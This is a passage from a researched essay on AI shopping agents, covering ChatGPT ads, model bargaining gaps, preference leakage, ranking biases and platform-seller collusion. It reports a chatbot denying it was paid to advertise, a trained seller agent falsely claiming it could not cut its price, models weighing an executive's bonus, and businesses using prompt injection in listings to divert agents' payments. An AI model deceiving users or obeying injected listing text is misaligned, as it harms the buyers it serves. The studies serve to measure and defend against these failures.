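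The ads appear below the answer with a label. OpenAI describes the system that selects them as separate from the one that writes replies. *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (EconoTimes, 2026) explains that a language model reads the conversation and suggests ads that might fit. Because the systems are separate, a fault in the ad system can't delay an answer. The model writing the answer also doesn't need any information about who is advertising, which would remove the route that Wu and colleagues tested. But OpenAI could still change what it tells or trains that model to do.

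OpenAI changed its ad rules four times between March and August 2026, when it began to allow some health and finance ads (Southern, 2026, *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT*). In September it started testing Sponsored Agents, which let users who click an ad start a conversation with an agent that the advertiser sponsors (OpenAI, *Reimagining advertising with AI*). The promise about ChatGPT's own answers doesn't obviously cover that agent's answers, and users who move between the two conversations may not distinguish them.

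Google can show ads above, below and, in some countries, inside the AI Overviews on its search pages, according to *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026). Anthropic has said it will keep its assistant, Claude, free of ads.

### An outside check on ChatGPT

Lurie, Encarnación, Friedler and Metaxa tested ads in the live ChatGPT product with 91 accounts simulating users of different incomes and ethnic backgrounds. Communicate Online's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them* reports that they collected 3,602 ads from 191 advertisers in more than 127,000 conversations. The ads were clearly separate from the answers and usually promoted a company instead of a particular product.

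Accounts with lower incomes were more likely to get ads. Each additional $1,000 of median household income multiplied the odds by 0.98, so $10,000 more would lower them by nearly a fifth. The researchers could not tell why. In the flight experiment, better-off customers got more sponsored recommendations. This doesn't conflict with the ad result, because the flight experiment measured bias in the answers themselves rather than ads placed below them.

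The audit supports OpenAI's account of where the ads appear. It can't confirm that the answers are independent, because an answer could favour an advertiser without containing an ad. Testing that would mean comparing answers to the same request with and without a paying sponsor.

Both flight studies use models from spring 2026 or earlier. *Loyalty Capture* (November 2026) tests newer models on a conflict of interest inside a company. In one trial, a model calculated in its reasoning that ending a research programme would raise operating income from just below the chief executive's bonus target to just above it. The paper notes that models sometimes mention such a bonus openly and treat it as a business reason rather than an interest to set aside. A shopping agent would make the same mistake if it treated its operator's commission as one more reason to choose a product.

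### What people notice

The evidence so far suggests that most buyers can't spot a paid recommendation. If they could, q, the chance of losing a steered buyer, would be higher and steering would pay less often. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 people chose a book to receive from a large catalogue, using either an ordinary search engine or a chat agent that ran on one of five frontier models. The researchers had randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored, and both the search engine and the agent promoted those.

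People chose a sponsored book 22.4% of the time with the search engine, slightly above the 20% expected by chance, and 61.2% of the time with the chat agent. Most participants did not notice the promotion, and "Sponsored" labels did not significantly reduce the effect. When the researchers told the model to hide the promotion, fewer than 10% detected it. People may be easier to sway over a book they are given than over a $1,350 flight, so the effect might be smaller for expensive purchases.

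*Ads That Talk Back*, an earlier and smaller experiment by Tang, Sun and colleagues, put ads inside the answers of chatbots that ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. Only 51.7% of the people shown a disclosure noticed it, and only two clicked on it. People who got ads from GPT-4o rated the chatbot as more helpful than people who got no ads did, and they viewed the products most favourably when there was no disclosure. One participant asked the chatbot whether it was being paid to advertise, and it said no. Each group had only about 30 people, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the overall pattern agrees with the book experiment.

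Labels also affect where people prefer an ad to appear. *LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) collected 18,576 human judgments on answers that differed only in where the ad appeared. Labelling the ad as sponsored shifted preferences towards placing it at the end, which is roughly what ChatGPT does now. But people liked the more visible positions less overall, so a company that wants its ads both noticed and welcome has some reason to blend them into the answer and drop the label.

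### Does Walmart's assistant make people spend more?

Walmart's chief executive, John Furner, has told investors that users of its assistant, Sparky, spend 35% more. Owens and Law treat this as a premium that Sparky extracts and expect it to grow as agents learn more about their users.

Orders placed with Sparky could be larger because it mainly attracts people with bigger orders. Suppose a big weekly shop comes to $150 and a quick top-up to $50. If big shops make up 30% of the orders placed without Sparky and 58% of those placed with it, the average orders are $80 and $108. Orders placed with Sparky are then 35% larger on average, even though Sparky hasn't changed any of them.

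Walmart could test whether Sparky raises spending by offering it to a random half of its customers and comparing that whole half, including those who never use it, with the other half. It would need to track total spending for several months, because a customer who adds detergent to today's order may not buy any next week.

Even a real increase wouldn't prove that Sparky favored Walmart over shoppers. A shopper who asks for help with a barbecue might spend more because the assistant reminded her of charcoal, or because it recommended expensive ribs when cheaper ones would have done. Walmart earns more in both cases, so its sales figures aren't enough to tell good advice from steering.

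## What happens when the seller has the stronger negotiating agent?

An agent that earns nothing from sellers can still leave its user paying too much if the seller's agent is better at bargaining. Suppose a shop lists a pair of headphones at $179 and would go down to $150. One buyer's agent could get them for $155 but settles at $170 because its operator earns a percentage of the price. Another buyer's agent has no such incentive but bargains less well, and it also settles at $170. Both buyers pay $15 more than the first agent could have negotiated, and their receipts don't show why.

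Ending the commission would fix the agent that earns one, but it would do nothing for the agent with the weaker model. A better model would help that agent without making the commissioned agent act more in the buyer's interest.

### A week of haggling in an office

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) is unusual among bargaining experiments because people traded their own belongings. In December 2025, 69 Anthropic employees each received $100 to spend. Claude interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agents should behave. The agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals on the company's messaging system without consulting anyone.

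Four copies of the market ran at once. In two of them, every agent was Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's frontier model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's smallest model, instead. Only one of the four markets was real, an all-Opus one, and participants did not learn which until they had filled in a survey. There the agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and people brought in the goods and exchanged them.

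The table shows how much difference it made to have Opus instead of Haiku. The p-value is the probability of seeing a gap at least this large if the model made no difference.

| Outcome | Effect of having Opus | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sold | 6.6 points higher | 0.057 |
| Price received for the same item | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
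| Price paid for the same item | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |
| Satisfaction with a deal (scale of 1 to 7) | 0.22 higher | 0.378 |

These sums are small, but the average price was only $20.05. In the most striking case, the same seller sold a broken folding bike to the same buyer for $38 when Haiku negotiated for the seller and $65 when Opus did.

The average price was $24.18 when an Opus agent sold to a Haiku agent and $18.63 when both agents were Opus. The $5.55 gap is more than twice the $2.45 in the table. This may be because Haiku does especially badly against Opus, or because Haiku buyers happened to buy more expensive items. Anthropic compared the same items for the estimates in the table but does not mention doing so for these two averages, so $2.45 is the safer figure. Even that could be too high if Opus agents were better at finding bargains in the first place.

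People hardly noticed the difference between the models. On a scale where 4 means fair to both sides, they rated Opus's deals at 4.05 and Haiku's at 4.06. Of the 28 participants who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's, a split that chance could easily produce. They could compare their results from all four markets, whereas an ordinary buyer sees only one. But 28 people are too few to show that nobody can tell the difference. If buyers generally can't, an operator that saves money by running a weak model risks losing very few of them.

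Telling an agent to be aggressive didn't make up for a weaker model. Sellers who asked for hard bargaining got about $6 more per item, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. After Anthropic controlled for the asking prices, the advantage shrank to about $1 and was no longer statistically significant. Buyers who asked for hard bargaining paid 56 cents more, which was not significant either. Anthropic acknowledges other research that found the way people instruct their agents does affect the results.

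The traders were colleagues who had volunteered, and at least one asked his agent not to seem like a haggler. The stakes were low. All the models came from one developer, which sells the better model and so has an interest in showing that it is worth having. No shop took part, and a business that bargains for a living would probably push harder than a colleague selling unwanted belongings.

### Blunders fade, but the price gaps remain

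Earlier simulations had a shopper's agent haggle with a merchant's over 100 products, using models that are now old. When both agents ran on DeepSeek-R1, they settled about 6% below the retail price on average. Buyers paid 1% to 2% more when their agent ran on GPT-3.5 or a small Qwen model instead, while sellers took in 7% to 14% less when theirs did. Buyers had less to lose because the normal discount was so small that losing all of it would have raised the price they paid by only about 6.5%.

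Some of the weaker agents also made basic mistakes. Qwen2.5-7B accepted a price above its budget in about 12% of negotiations and GPT-3.5 in about 6%. Several models sometimes paid more than the retail price, often after telling the seller's agent what they could spend. Agents with generous budgets tended to accept the first price they could afford. Other agents kept asking for a discount after the seller had named its final price, until the negotiation ran out of rounds.

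Newer models rarely agree to deals that lose money. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations over a wholesale contract with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. The agents had instructions to reject any deal that would lose money. Among the three weakest models, 19.2% of negotiations still ended in a deal that lost money for one side, and GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B accounted for nearly all of those. The three strongest models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max, made no such deals when they bargained against copies of themselves.

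Avoiding bad deals isn't the same as getting good ones. Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, matched five models from 2025 against each other in 15,000 negotiations. They measured the buyer's share of the gains as

(b − p)/(b − s)

where b is the most the buyer would pay, s is the least the seller would accept and p is the price they agree on. The table applies some of their results to a buyer who would pay up to $200 for headphones that the shop would sell for $120.

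| Buyer's model | Seller's model | Buyer's share | Price she would pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | DeepSeek-V3 | 61.8% | $151 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-V3 | 48.5% | $161 |
| o3 | o3 | 32.3% | $174 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | o3 | 11.6% | $191 |

Against a seller using o3, a buyer using o3 would pay $17 less than one using Gemini 2.5 Flash. But equal models don't guarantee an even split. If both sides moved from DeepSeek-V3 to o3, the price would rise by $13. The seller names the first price in this experiment, and o3 gains more from that advantage than DeepSeek-V3 does.

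As a seller, o3 opened at about three times its cost, while the other models opened at about twice theirs. It then lowered its price quickly enough to close 95.6% of the deals that could benefit both sides. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the most accommodating buyer, yet it won the smallest share of the gains and completed the fewest deals. It kept 17% of the gains in the fifth of negotiations where the buyer's limit was lowest, compared with 30% in the fifth where it was highest. A weak agent may therefore cost its user proportionally more on small purchases.

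### A strong model can be a weak bargainer

A model's general ability is a poor predictor of how well it will bargain. When Liang and Xu paired the three strongest models with each other, Gemini 3 Pro took 66.7% of the gains as a buyer and 47.9% as a seller. Qwen3-Max, Alibaba's flagship, took only 27.3% as a seller. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) likewise found no consistent link between a model's size and how well it bargained.

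Among one company's models, the stronger one did win the larger share of the gains. Against a GPT-5-mini seller, a buyer got 41.9% of the gains with GPT-5-mini and 52.3% with GPT-5.2. The same upgrade helped less against a GPT-5.2 seller, raising the buyer's share only from 35.2% to 37.9%. The $17 saving against o3 suggests that a better agent can still help against a strong seller, though Gemini 2.5 Flash, the starting point for that comparison, was an unusually poor buyer.

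The stronger agent's advantage may come more from bold opening offers than from understanding the other side. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* by Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), agents could work out what the other side valued but did not reliably use that knowledge to get a better deal. Opening offers largely determined the outcome, which fits o3's success with high opening prices.

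Models released in 2026 still differ a good deal in how well they bargain. *E-Commerce Bench* (August 2026) had 18 models run a simulated business for a year, including haggling with suppliers. On a scale where accepting a supplier's first quote scored 0.50, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.811 and Kimi K2.6 scored 0.596, so Opus gained about three times as much by bargaining. The buyer's model affected the results more than the type of supplier did.

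### Choosing a tougher agent

People often do better in a negotiation when they hire a negotiator who cares less about reaching a deal than they do. The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out in 1960 that delegation can bring this kind of advantage. A human with exactly the right degree of indifference is hard to find, but a company can adjust an AI agent's preferences much more freely. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) propose treating bargaining between AI agents as a two-stage game in which each side first chooses its agent's preferences, and then the agents bargain.

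They sketch this game without solving it, but a simple example shows the problem. The buyer and the shop again have $80 to divide. Each can choose a moderate agent, which asks for an even split but will accept $20 rather than lose the deal, or a tough agent, which insists on $60. The buyer's gain comes first in each cell.

| | Shop's agent is moderate | Shop's agent is tough |
|---|---|---|
| **Buyer's agent is moderate** | $40, $40 | $20, $60 |
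| **Buyer's agent is tough** | $60, $20 | No deal |

The buyer wants a tough agent if the shop's agent is moderate, because $60 is better than $40, but a moderate one if the shop's agent is tough, because $20 is better than nothing. The shop is in the same position, so the side that visibly commits to toughness first gets the better deal. Shops are good at this because a posted price is in effect a tough agent that everybody can see.

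If neither side can see what the other has chosen, both may pick tough agents and lose the sale. In this example's equilibrium, each side picks a tough agent half the time. A quarter of the sales then fail, and each side gains $30 on average instead of $40. Hadfield and Koh warn of a "race to the bottom" in which the freedom to shape agents' preferences destroys some of the value the two sides could have shared.

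Liang and Xu tested part of this idea by changing how patient the agents were. They told both agents how much each side's payoff would shrink with every round. At a patience of 0.9, a deal in the third round is worth 81% of the same deal in the first, and at 0.4 it is worth 16%. When the three strongest models bargained with each other, buyers got 80.6% of the gains if they were the patient side and 46.1% if the seller was. That difference is far larger than any produced by swapping one strong model for another.

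This doesn't necessarily contradict the office experiment, where instructions to be aggressive achieved nothing. Those instructions mostly concerned style, and the other agent didn't know about them. In the wholesale experiment, patience was part of the payoff each agent was trying to maximise, and both agents knew the numbers. A limit that the other side believes in may work better than a request to drive a hard bargain.

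A buyer or seller can also exaggerate their patience to their own agent. When a seller's true patience was 0.7 and the buyer's agent had a patience of 0.9, seven of the nine models earned the seller more if the seller told them its patience was 0.9. Only three earned a buyer more when she exaggerated in the same way, so sellers had a fairly general reason to start exaggerating but buyers did not. Liang and Xu kept the other side's setting fixed throughout, so they did not test what happens when both sides exaggerate.

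There is little sign so far that tougher agents make deals fail. All 1,440 negotiations between the strongest models from different companies ended in agreement, and o3 made the toughest opening offers but still reached agreement at a high rate. Today's models also tend to settle near an even split. Bargaining theory predicts that an impatient buyer facing a patient seller will get about 13% of the gains, but with the nine models she got 40% on average. This tendency protects the weaker side, but that protection would disappear if developers trained it out of the models.

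### Who gets the better agent?

The price of a better model is not much of an obstacle. Bergemann and colleagues report that, at the time of their experiments, Gemini 2.5 Flash cost $0.30 per million tokens read and $2.50 per million tokens written, while o3 cost $2 and $8. A negotiation that involved reading 50,000 tokens and writing 20,000 would cost about 7 cents with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 26 cents with o3. In the headphones example, spending the extra 19 cents would save the buyer $17.

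But the operator usually chooses the model and pays for it, while the buyer gets the saving. If the operator also earns 8% of the price, getting the buyer $17 off costs it about $1.30 in lost commission on top of the 19 cents. It might decide that the cheaper model is good enough. The operator would then be disloyal to the buyer in choosing that model, even if the model bargained for her as well as it could. A flat fee would remove the lost commission, but the operator would still have to pay the 19 cents. The buyer would gladly pay that herself if she knew it would save her $17.

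Cheaper models won't close the gap by themselves, because shops can also upgrade for less, and the price a buyer pays depends on how her agent compares with the shop's.

Shops also have an advantage because they sell the same things over and over. If specially training its agent earns a shop an extra $2 per sale, the training is worth $200,000 over 100,000 sales. A buyer who trained her own agent to buy one pair of headphones would save only $2.

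In *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained an open-weight Qwen model with 30 billion parameters, small by current standards, to sell to three buyers with secret budgets, and rewarded it for profit. The seller couldn't bargain at length with all three, so it had to work out which one could pay most.

At first, the seller's agent often agreed to sell below cost. During training, it learned to avoid this, then to close more deals, and finally to hold out for higher prices. By the end, it captured about 68% of the difference between its cost and the list price when it made a sale, up from about 5%. About 97% of its sales went to the buyer with the largest budget. Its most common tactic was to claim that it could not lower the price. In one negotiation, it told two buyers in turn that it could not go below the list price of $34.99, although the item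 had cost it $18.75.

The trained seller also beat DeepSeek-V3.1 and Kimi K2.6, both much larger models. Kimi K2.6 bargained worst in *E-Commerce Bench*, though, so beating it is a fairly low standard. The experiment also favored a seller that insists on the list price, because during training one of the three buyers could always afford it. A shop with plenty of headphones in stock, by contrast, doesn't have to choose between customers.

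Buyers can benefit from training too. The buyers in this experiment ran on a version of the same Qwen model that had already learned to bargain for itself and walk away from poor offers. An operator with a million users could spread the cost of such training as easily as a large shop could, and volunteers could share a trained open-weight model with people who run their own software. Whether an operator would pay for the training depends on whether it gains when its users pay less. People who rely on a small model that fits on their phone are likely to be the worst off.

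A buyer can also make up for a weak agent by going elsewhere. In *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators*, buyers did worse against a monopoly seller whichever model they used. If a dozen shops stock the same headphones, an agent that gets a price from each needs little skill at haggling. A seller's stronger agent matters most when there is only one seller, as with a used bike or a repair that only the manufacturer can do.

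## How can a seller exploit an agent that is loyal to the buyer?

An agent that takes no commissions and bargains well can still cost its user money. A seller may work out from the agent's questions how much the user would pay, or present its headphones in a way that the agent's model tends to favour. The seller can do either without paying the operator.

### Guessing the buyer's limit

The way an agent shops may accidentally reveal its buyer's willingness to pay, the highest price at which the buyer would still buy. Alavi and Nozari (2026) call this preference leakage in *When Agents Shop for You*.

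The experiment used three agents, all running Claude Haiku 4.5. A buyer's agent shopped for wireless headphones, and a seller's agent had five pairs for sale, priced from $49.99 to $399.99. A third agent then read the transcript and estimated the most the buyer would pay. It didn't have the price list, but it could see any prices mentioned in the conversation.

In half of the 720 conversations, the buyer's agent had a short description of its user but no budget. The users included a graduate student for whom every dollar mattered, a consultant who often flew, and a serious audiophile. Alavi and Nozari had privately assigned each of the six descriptions a willingness to pay. In the other half, the agent had only a maximum budget and an order to keep it secret.

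| Most the user would pay | Average estimate when the agent had a description | Average estimate when the agent had a secret budget |
|---|---|---|
| $50 | $88 | $111 |
| $100 | $104 | $155 |
| $150 | $163 | $185 |
| $200 | $260 | $185 |
| $300 | $377 | $211 |
| $500 | $510 | $222 |

For each extra dollar a user would pay, these estimates rose on average by $1.00 for agents with a description and by $0.21 for agents with a secret budget.

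Although the slope was 1.00, the estimates missed by $48 on average, compared with $92 for the secret budgets. Nearly all of that difference comes from the $500 users, whose secret budgets the third agent missed by $278. For the other five levels, the average error was $49, compared with $55 for the secret budgets. The descriptions mainly helped the agent tell the $500 users from everyone else.

The agents often said who they were shopping for, which could explain the result, so Alavi and Nozari had another copy of the model delete any mention of jobs, lifestyles, possessions and personal finances while keeping the questions, the products and the reactions to prices. The slope fell only to 0.93. An agent shopping for the student still asked whether a better pair was worth another $40, and one shopping for the audiophile still asked about lossless sound and did not object to the $399.99 pair.

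Alavi and Nozari conclude that the information comes from how the agent shops, not from what it says about its user. The test doesn't fully separate the two. The seller's agent had read the original messages, so its headphone recommendations reflected them, and those recommendations stayed in the transcript. Some mentions of money also remained, such as a request for something "reasonably priced". In another test, Alavi and Nozari removed all financial language from the descriptions before the agents shopped, and the slope was 0.85.

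### What a shop could do with the estimate

Suppose a shop pays $90 for each pair of headphones, and 100 people send their agents to ask about buying a pair. Half would pay up to $150. The other half, including the buyer with the noisy commute, would pay up to $200. If the shop has to charge everyone the same, its best price is $150, which earns it a profit of $6,000. At $200 it would sell only 50 pairs and earn $5,500.

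Now suppose the shop lists the headphones at $200 and lets its agent take $50 off for anyone who seems to be a $150 customer. In the experiment, the estimates averaged $163 for the $150 customers and $260 for the $200 customers, so the shop could give the discount to anyone estimated below about $210. If it sorts 80% of each group correctly, 40 of the 50 $200 customers pay full price and ten get the discount. Of the 50 $150 customers, 40 get the discount and ten leave without buying.

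The shop then earns $7,400, or $1,400 more than before. The 40 customers who pay full price lose $50 each, or $2,000 in total. The shop gains $600 less than they lose because it misses out on that much profit from the ten lost sales. The scheme earns more than a single price whenever the shop sorts more than about 55% of its customers correctly, so even a rough estimate is useful.

The same information can help people who can't pay as much. If the headphones cost the shop $120, its most profitable single price is $200, which is too much for customers who can pay only $150. The discount lets them buy a pair. Alavi and Nozari cite earlier research in which personalised prices raised sellers' profits substantially but had mixed effects on consumers.

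Competition limits what a shop can gain, because the commuter's agent can look for the same pair at $150 elsewhere. This experiment also tested only conversations, and the shop may learn less from agents that order through its ordinary web pages, as most do, because it sees clicks instead of questions.

The experiment also covered only one product and one model, and it had no real buyers. Alavi and Nozari decided that the consultant would pay $200, and the third agent came fairly close to the figures they had in mind. This shows that a stereotype can pass from the description to the seller, but a real consultant might refuse to spend more than $80. The stereotypes were also sometimes vague, as three descriptions of a $300 buyer led to average estimates of $290, $386 and $480. Using the same model in every role may also have made the transcripts easier to read.

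### Keeping the limit private

Alavi and Nozari argue that telling an agent to be discreet cannot stop it from giving information away, because it does so by doing its job well. They did not test this directly, since only the agents with a numeric budget were told to keep anything secret. Those agents gave away much less. A worried user could therefore give her agent a secret ceiling and a list of features instead of describing her life. But some older models have told sellers their budgets, and the agent would know less about which pair suits her.

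The paper proposes three other defences, all untested:

- **A go-between that rewrites the request.** "A consultant who flies every week" becomes "comfortable headphones with strong noise cancelling" before it reaches the agent that talks to the seller. But the features themselves are a clue, because someone who asks for lossless sound probably isn't looking for a $50 pair.
- **Changing profiles.** The agent presents a somewhat different customer on each visit, which makes any one conversation a poorer guide to its user. It may also come back with headphones that suit the invented customer better than the real one.
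- **Pooling buyers.** One service shops for many people, so no seller can connect a conversation with a particular person. This prevents a shop from building up a file on her, but a shop that sets its price during the conversation doesn't need to know who she is.

Agents may leak more about their users as they learn more about them. *Paying to Know* (2026) observes that almost no agent yet has a model of its user's tastes and limits, and warns that such a profile becomes a liability if it reveals her willingness to pay. A profile can also cost her money without reaching a seller. *Et Tu, Brute?* (2026) gives the example of an agent that infers its user has a high income and suggests an expensive option, though she asked for the cheapest.

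### Position, badges and rewritten listings

A seller that knows nothing about the buyer can still learn what her agent tends to pick. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock online shop called ACES to measure this. An agent saw eight products at a time and chose one. The researchers shuffled the products' positions and randomly varied their prices, ratings, review counts and tags to separate the effect of each. The table shows some of their results for three models from 2025.

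| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of choosing a product that starts at 10%, with a "sponsored" tag | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| The same product with an "Overall Pick" tag from the platform | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Price rise that a move from the second row to the top row would offset | About 100% | About 100% | 17% |
| Average gain in market share from a rewritten description | 2.7 points | 5.6 points | 4.8 points |

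The sponsored tag made the models slightly less likely to choose a product. Unlike the flight-booking assistants that Wu and colleagues tested, these agents had no instructions to favour sponsors. But an advertiser usually buys a better position along with the tag, and the position can easily gain more selections than the tag loses. Moving one product from the bottom right corner to the middle of the top row raised its share of Claude Sonnet 4's choices about fivefold, from 4.5%.

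The platform's endorsement had a much larger effect than the sponsored tag. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, an endorsed seller could more than double its price without losing sales. Trusting the endorsement makes sense if the platform gives it to the best product, but the agent has no way to check whether it does.

Telling the agents to ignore position did little to change their choices. Adding an instruction to put price first weakened the effect of the endorsement, but some position bias remained. Replacing the web page with a plain text list did not remove that bias either.

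For the last row of the table, a second model rewrote one product's description to appeal to the buyer's agent, without inventing any features. This made no significant difference in three-quarters of the combinations of product category and model, but some of the other effects were very large. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the new description raised an iPhone case's share by 23.6 percentage points. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2026) also found that agents' choices in a shop shift substantially and predictably.

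Adding one sentence about a product can let a seller charge more for it. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) had models choose between two closely matched pairs of headphones. They added a claim to one pair and raised its price until the model chose it only half the time. A strong claim of popularity offset a price increase of 12.9% with GPT-4o, or about $17 on a $130 pair, but only 1.8% with Claude Sonnet. An expert recommendation offset increases of 19.8% and 1.6%, respectively. Saying that few were left in stock offset at most 2% with any model whose choices depended on the products.

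Some of this may be good judgement, since a product's popularity is some evidence of its quality if the claim is true. The effect of wording is harder to defend. Stating the share of buyers who kept the headphones, rather than the share who returned them, was worth 22.3% with GPT-4o and 7.6% with Claude Sonnet, although both statements give the same information.

### The first offer usually wins

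Agents that collect offers from several sellers tend to take the first one. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market from Microsoft in which customers' agents order from Mexican restaurants or hire contractors. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses, each with its own agent. A customer's agent searched for businesses, asked them about prices and services, received offers and paid.

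Every model strongly favoured the first offer it received. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 took it every time in some tests. GPT-4.1 was the least extreme, but when hiring contractors it still took the first offer 60% of the time, compared with 13.3% for the third. Bansal and colleagues estimate that answering first typically gives a seller a 10- to 30-fold advantage.

An agent that takes the first offer costs the buyer $24 if the fastest shop offers headphones at $179 and the next would have offered them at $155, though it does no harm when the offers are equal. If enough agents behave like this, shops gain more by answering faster than by charging less. An operator could prevent much of the damage by programming its software to collect several offers before the agent can pay.

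Giving the agents more choice made their results worse. Bansal and colleagues measured how much customers valued their orders, minus what they paid. When the search returned 100 businesses instead of three, this surplus fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its lowest reasoning setting and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. One likely reason is that agents contacted more unsuitable businesses and then accepted an early offer from one of them.

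Some businesses in the market also tried to manipulate the agents through their descriptions. They used false credentials, invented popularity, alarming claims about rivals, and prompt injection, which is text disguised as an instruction to the model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of this manipulation. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted most of it, though strong prompt injection sometimes worked on Gemini. With GPT-4o and two small open-weight models, prompt injection often diverted every payment to the manipulative business.

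### When the platform and the sellers learn the same tricks

Sellers write the listings and the platform ranks them, so both can profit from an agent's habits. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (Affonso, 2026) models what happens when each learns to do this separately. The collusion is "vertical" because a platform and its sellers do different jobs instead of competing with each other, and "tacit" because they never agree to collude.

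The model has one platform, six sellers and one shopping agent. The platform decides how far its ranking depends on quality and how far on sellers' bids for prominence. It also decides which product to endorse and whether to place a decoy, an option that makes another look better. Sellers choose how much to bid and how heavily to tailor their descriptions to the agent. All of them learn by trial and error over 20,000 rounds, repeating whatever earned them more. The agent doesn't learn. It gives each product a score:

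U = 0.15q − 0.30p + B

Here q is the product's quality, p is its price, and B is the sum of the agent's biases. The agent picks a product with probability proportional to e<sup>U</sup>.

The biases in this formula are very strong. Without any bias, the best product, with a quality of 0.90 and a price of 0.49, scores −0.012. The worst, with a quality of 0.20 and a price of 0.32, scores −0.066. The difference is only about 0.05, while being ranked first adds 1.30 to a product's score. If the worst product is ranked first and the best fourth, the agent picks the worst about three and a half times as often, other biases aside. Yet the consumer's gain is quality minus price, so they gain 0.41 from the best product and lose 0.12 on the worst.

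| Who learns to exploit the agent | Change in consumers' average gain |
|---|---|
| Platform only | −27.0% |
| Sellers only | +9.6% |
| Both | −37.1% |

If the two separate effects added up, consumers would lose 17.4%. They lose more than twice that because the platform's ranking determines which sellers benefit from tailoring their descriptions. When the platform ranks by quality, the best products are at the top, where a tailored description works best, so consumers gain. When it ranks by bids, a seller with a poor product can buy the top position and tailor its description to sell more from there. The worst product's share of sales rises from 5.5% to 18.6%.

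This change is abrupt. With the platform's rule held fixed, sellers' tactics helped consumers even when bids counted for two-thirds of the ranking. When bids alone determined the ranking, the same tactics cut consumers' gain by 69.2%. Affonso notes that competition law focuses on agreements between companies, and there isn't one here.

The simulations used no language model, and their results depend on how biased the agent is. With an agent that judged only quality and price, the extra harm from combining the two strategies fell from 19.7 percentage points to 0.7. Affonso based the position bias largely on the ACES results from 2025. The simulated platform also earns money only from winning bids and never loses a customer, however bad the products it promotes, so a real platform would have more reason to hold back. In the headphones example, never losing a customer would mean setting q, the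 chance of losing a steered buyer, to zero.

### Which habits have newer models lost?

Position bias seems to have weakened, at least in some settings. *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (2026) reports that changing the order of the options moved Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy by only one or two points. In *Does Rank Still Matter?*, Wadi and Ma (2026) compared field data on people with five models' behaviour in 7,000 shopping sessions. The agents inspected more listings than people did and were less deterred by a low rank. They were least likely to inspect listings in the middle. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) also found less position bias in most models than in people.

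However, the same model can show the bias in one test and not in another. GPT-4.1 strongly favoured the top row in ACES, where it saw eight different products, but chose almost evenly among three identical businesses in Magentic Marketplace. A poster on the ACES project by Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues features Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, and still reports position effects that differ between models, but doesn't give their sizes.

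Wadi and Ma found that a listing's position affected the final choice mainly when models used little reasoning, and that more reasoning reduced the disadvantage of middle listings in every model that showed one. An operator that limits reasoning to save money could therefore bring back a bias that the model otherwise avoids.

A seller can still sway a loyal agent by claiming that a product is popular. *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* reports that such claims lowered accuracy on shopping tasks by 18.5 to 24.5 points across all the models tested. The ACES poster also reports that agents still favour products with the platform's endorsement.

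Checking other websites doesn't necessarily protect the buyer. *LLMs Struggle to Rank Products Robustly* (Alhamoud) tested how the slant of product comparison articles affects models' rankings. The test covered 19 persuasion techniques and ten kinds of product, and all seven models, including GPT-5.4, were susceptible. A seller that can influence what reviewers write may therefore sway an agent that never reads the seller's page.

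## What changes when the platform that sells also supplies the buyer's agent?

A marketplace that supplies the buyer's agent decides how the agent chooses, and may be able to estimate what the buyer will pay from years of her orders. An outside seller has to work out both. Bundling means supplying the agent as part of another product, such as a marketplace or a search engine, or as that product's default. Amazon and Google both do this.

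### What Amazon's and Google's agents do

In May 2026 Amazon merged its shopping assistant, Rufus, with its home assistant, Alexa+, to create Alexa for Shopping. More than 300 million customers had used Rufus in 2025, according to Amazon Ads' *Agentic shopping is here. What does that mean for advertisers?* (2026). The new assistant answers questions that customers type into the app's main search bar. It also compares products, shows up to a year of price history and fills the cart. Amazon says a customer can tell it to buy a pair of headphones when they are 30% off, and it will pay with her default payment method.

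A second feature, Buy for Me, buys from other shops' websites. The customer taps a button and confirms the order, and Amazon's software completes the checkout with her address and card. The feature works for some products in Shop Direct, a programme that shows other shops' products in Amazon's search results. In March 2026, Amazon said Shop Direct had over 100 million products from more than 400,000 merchants, and that Buy for Me could order tens of millions of them (Retail TouchPoints, *Amazon Expands Shop Direct Program*, 2026).

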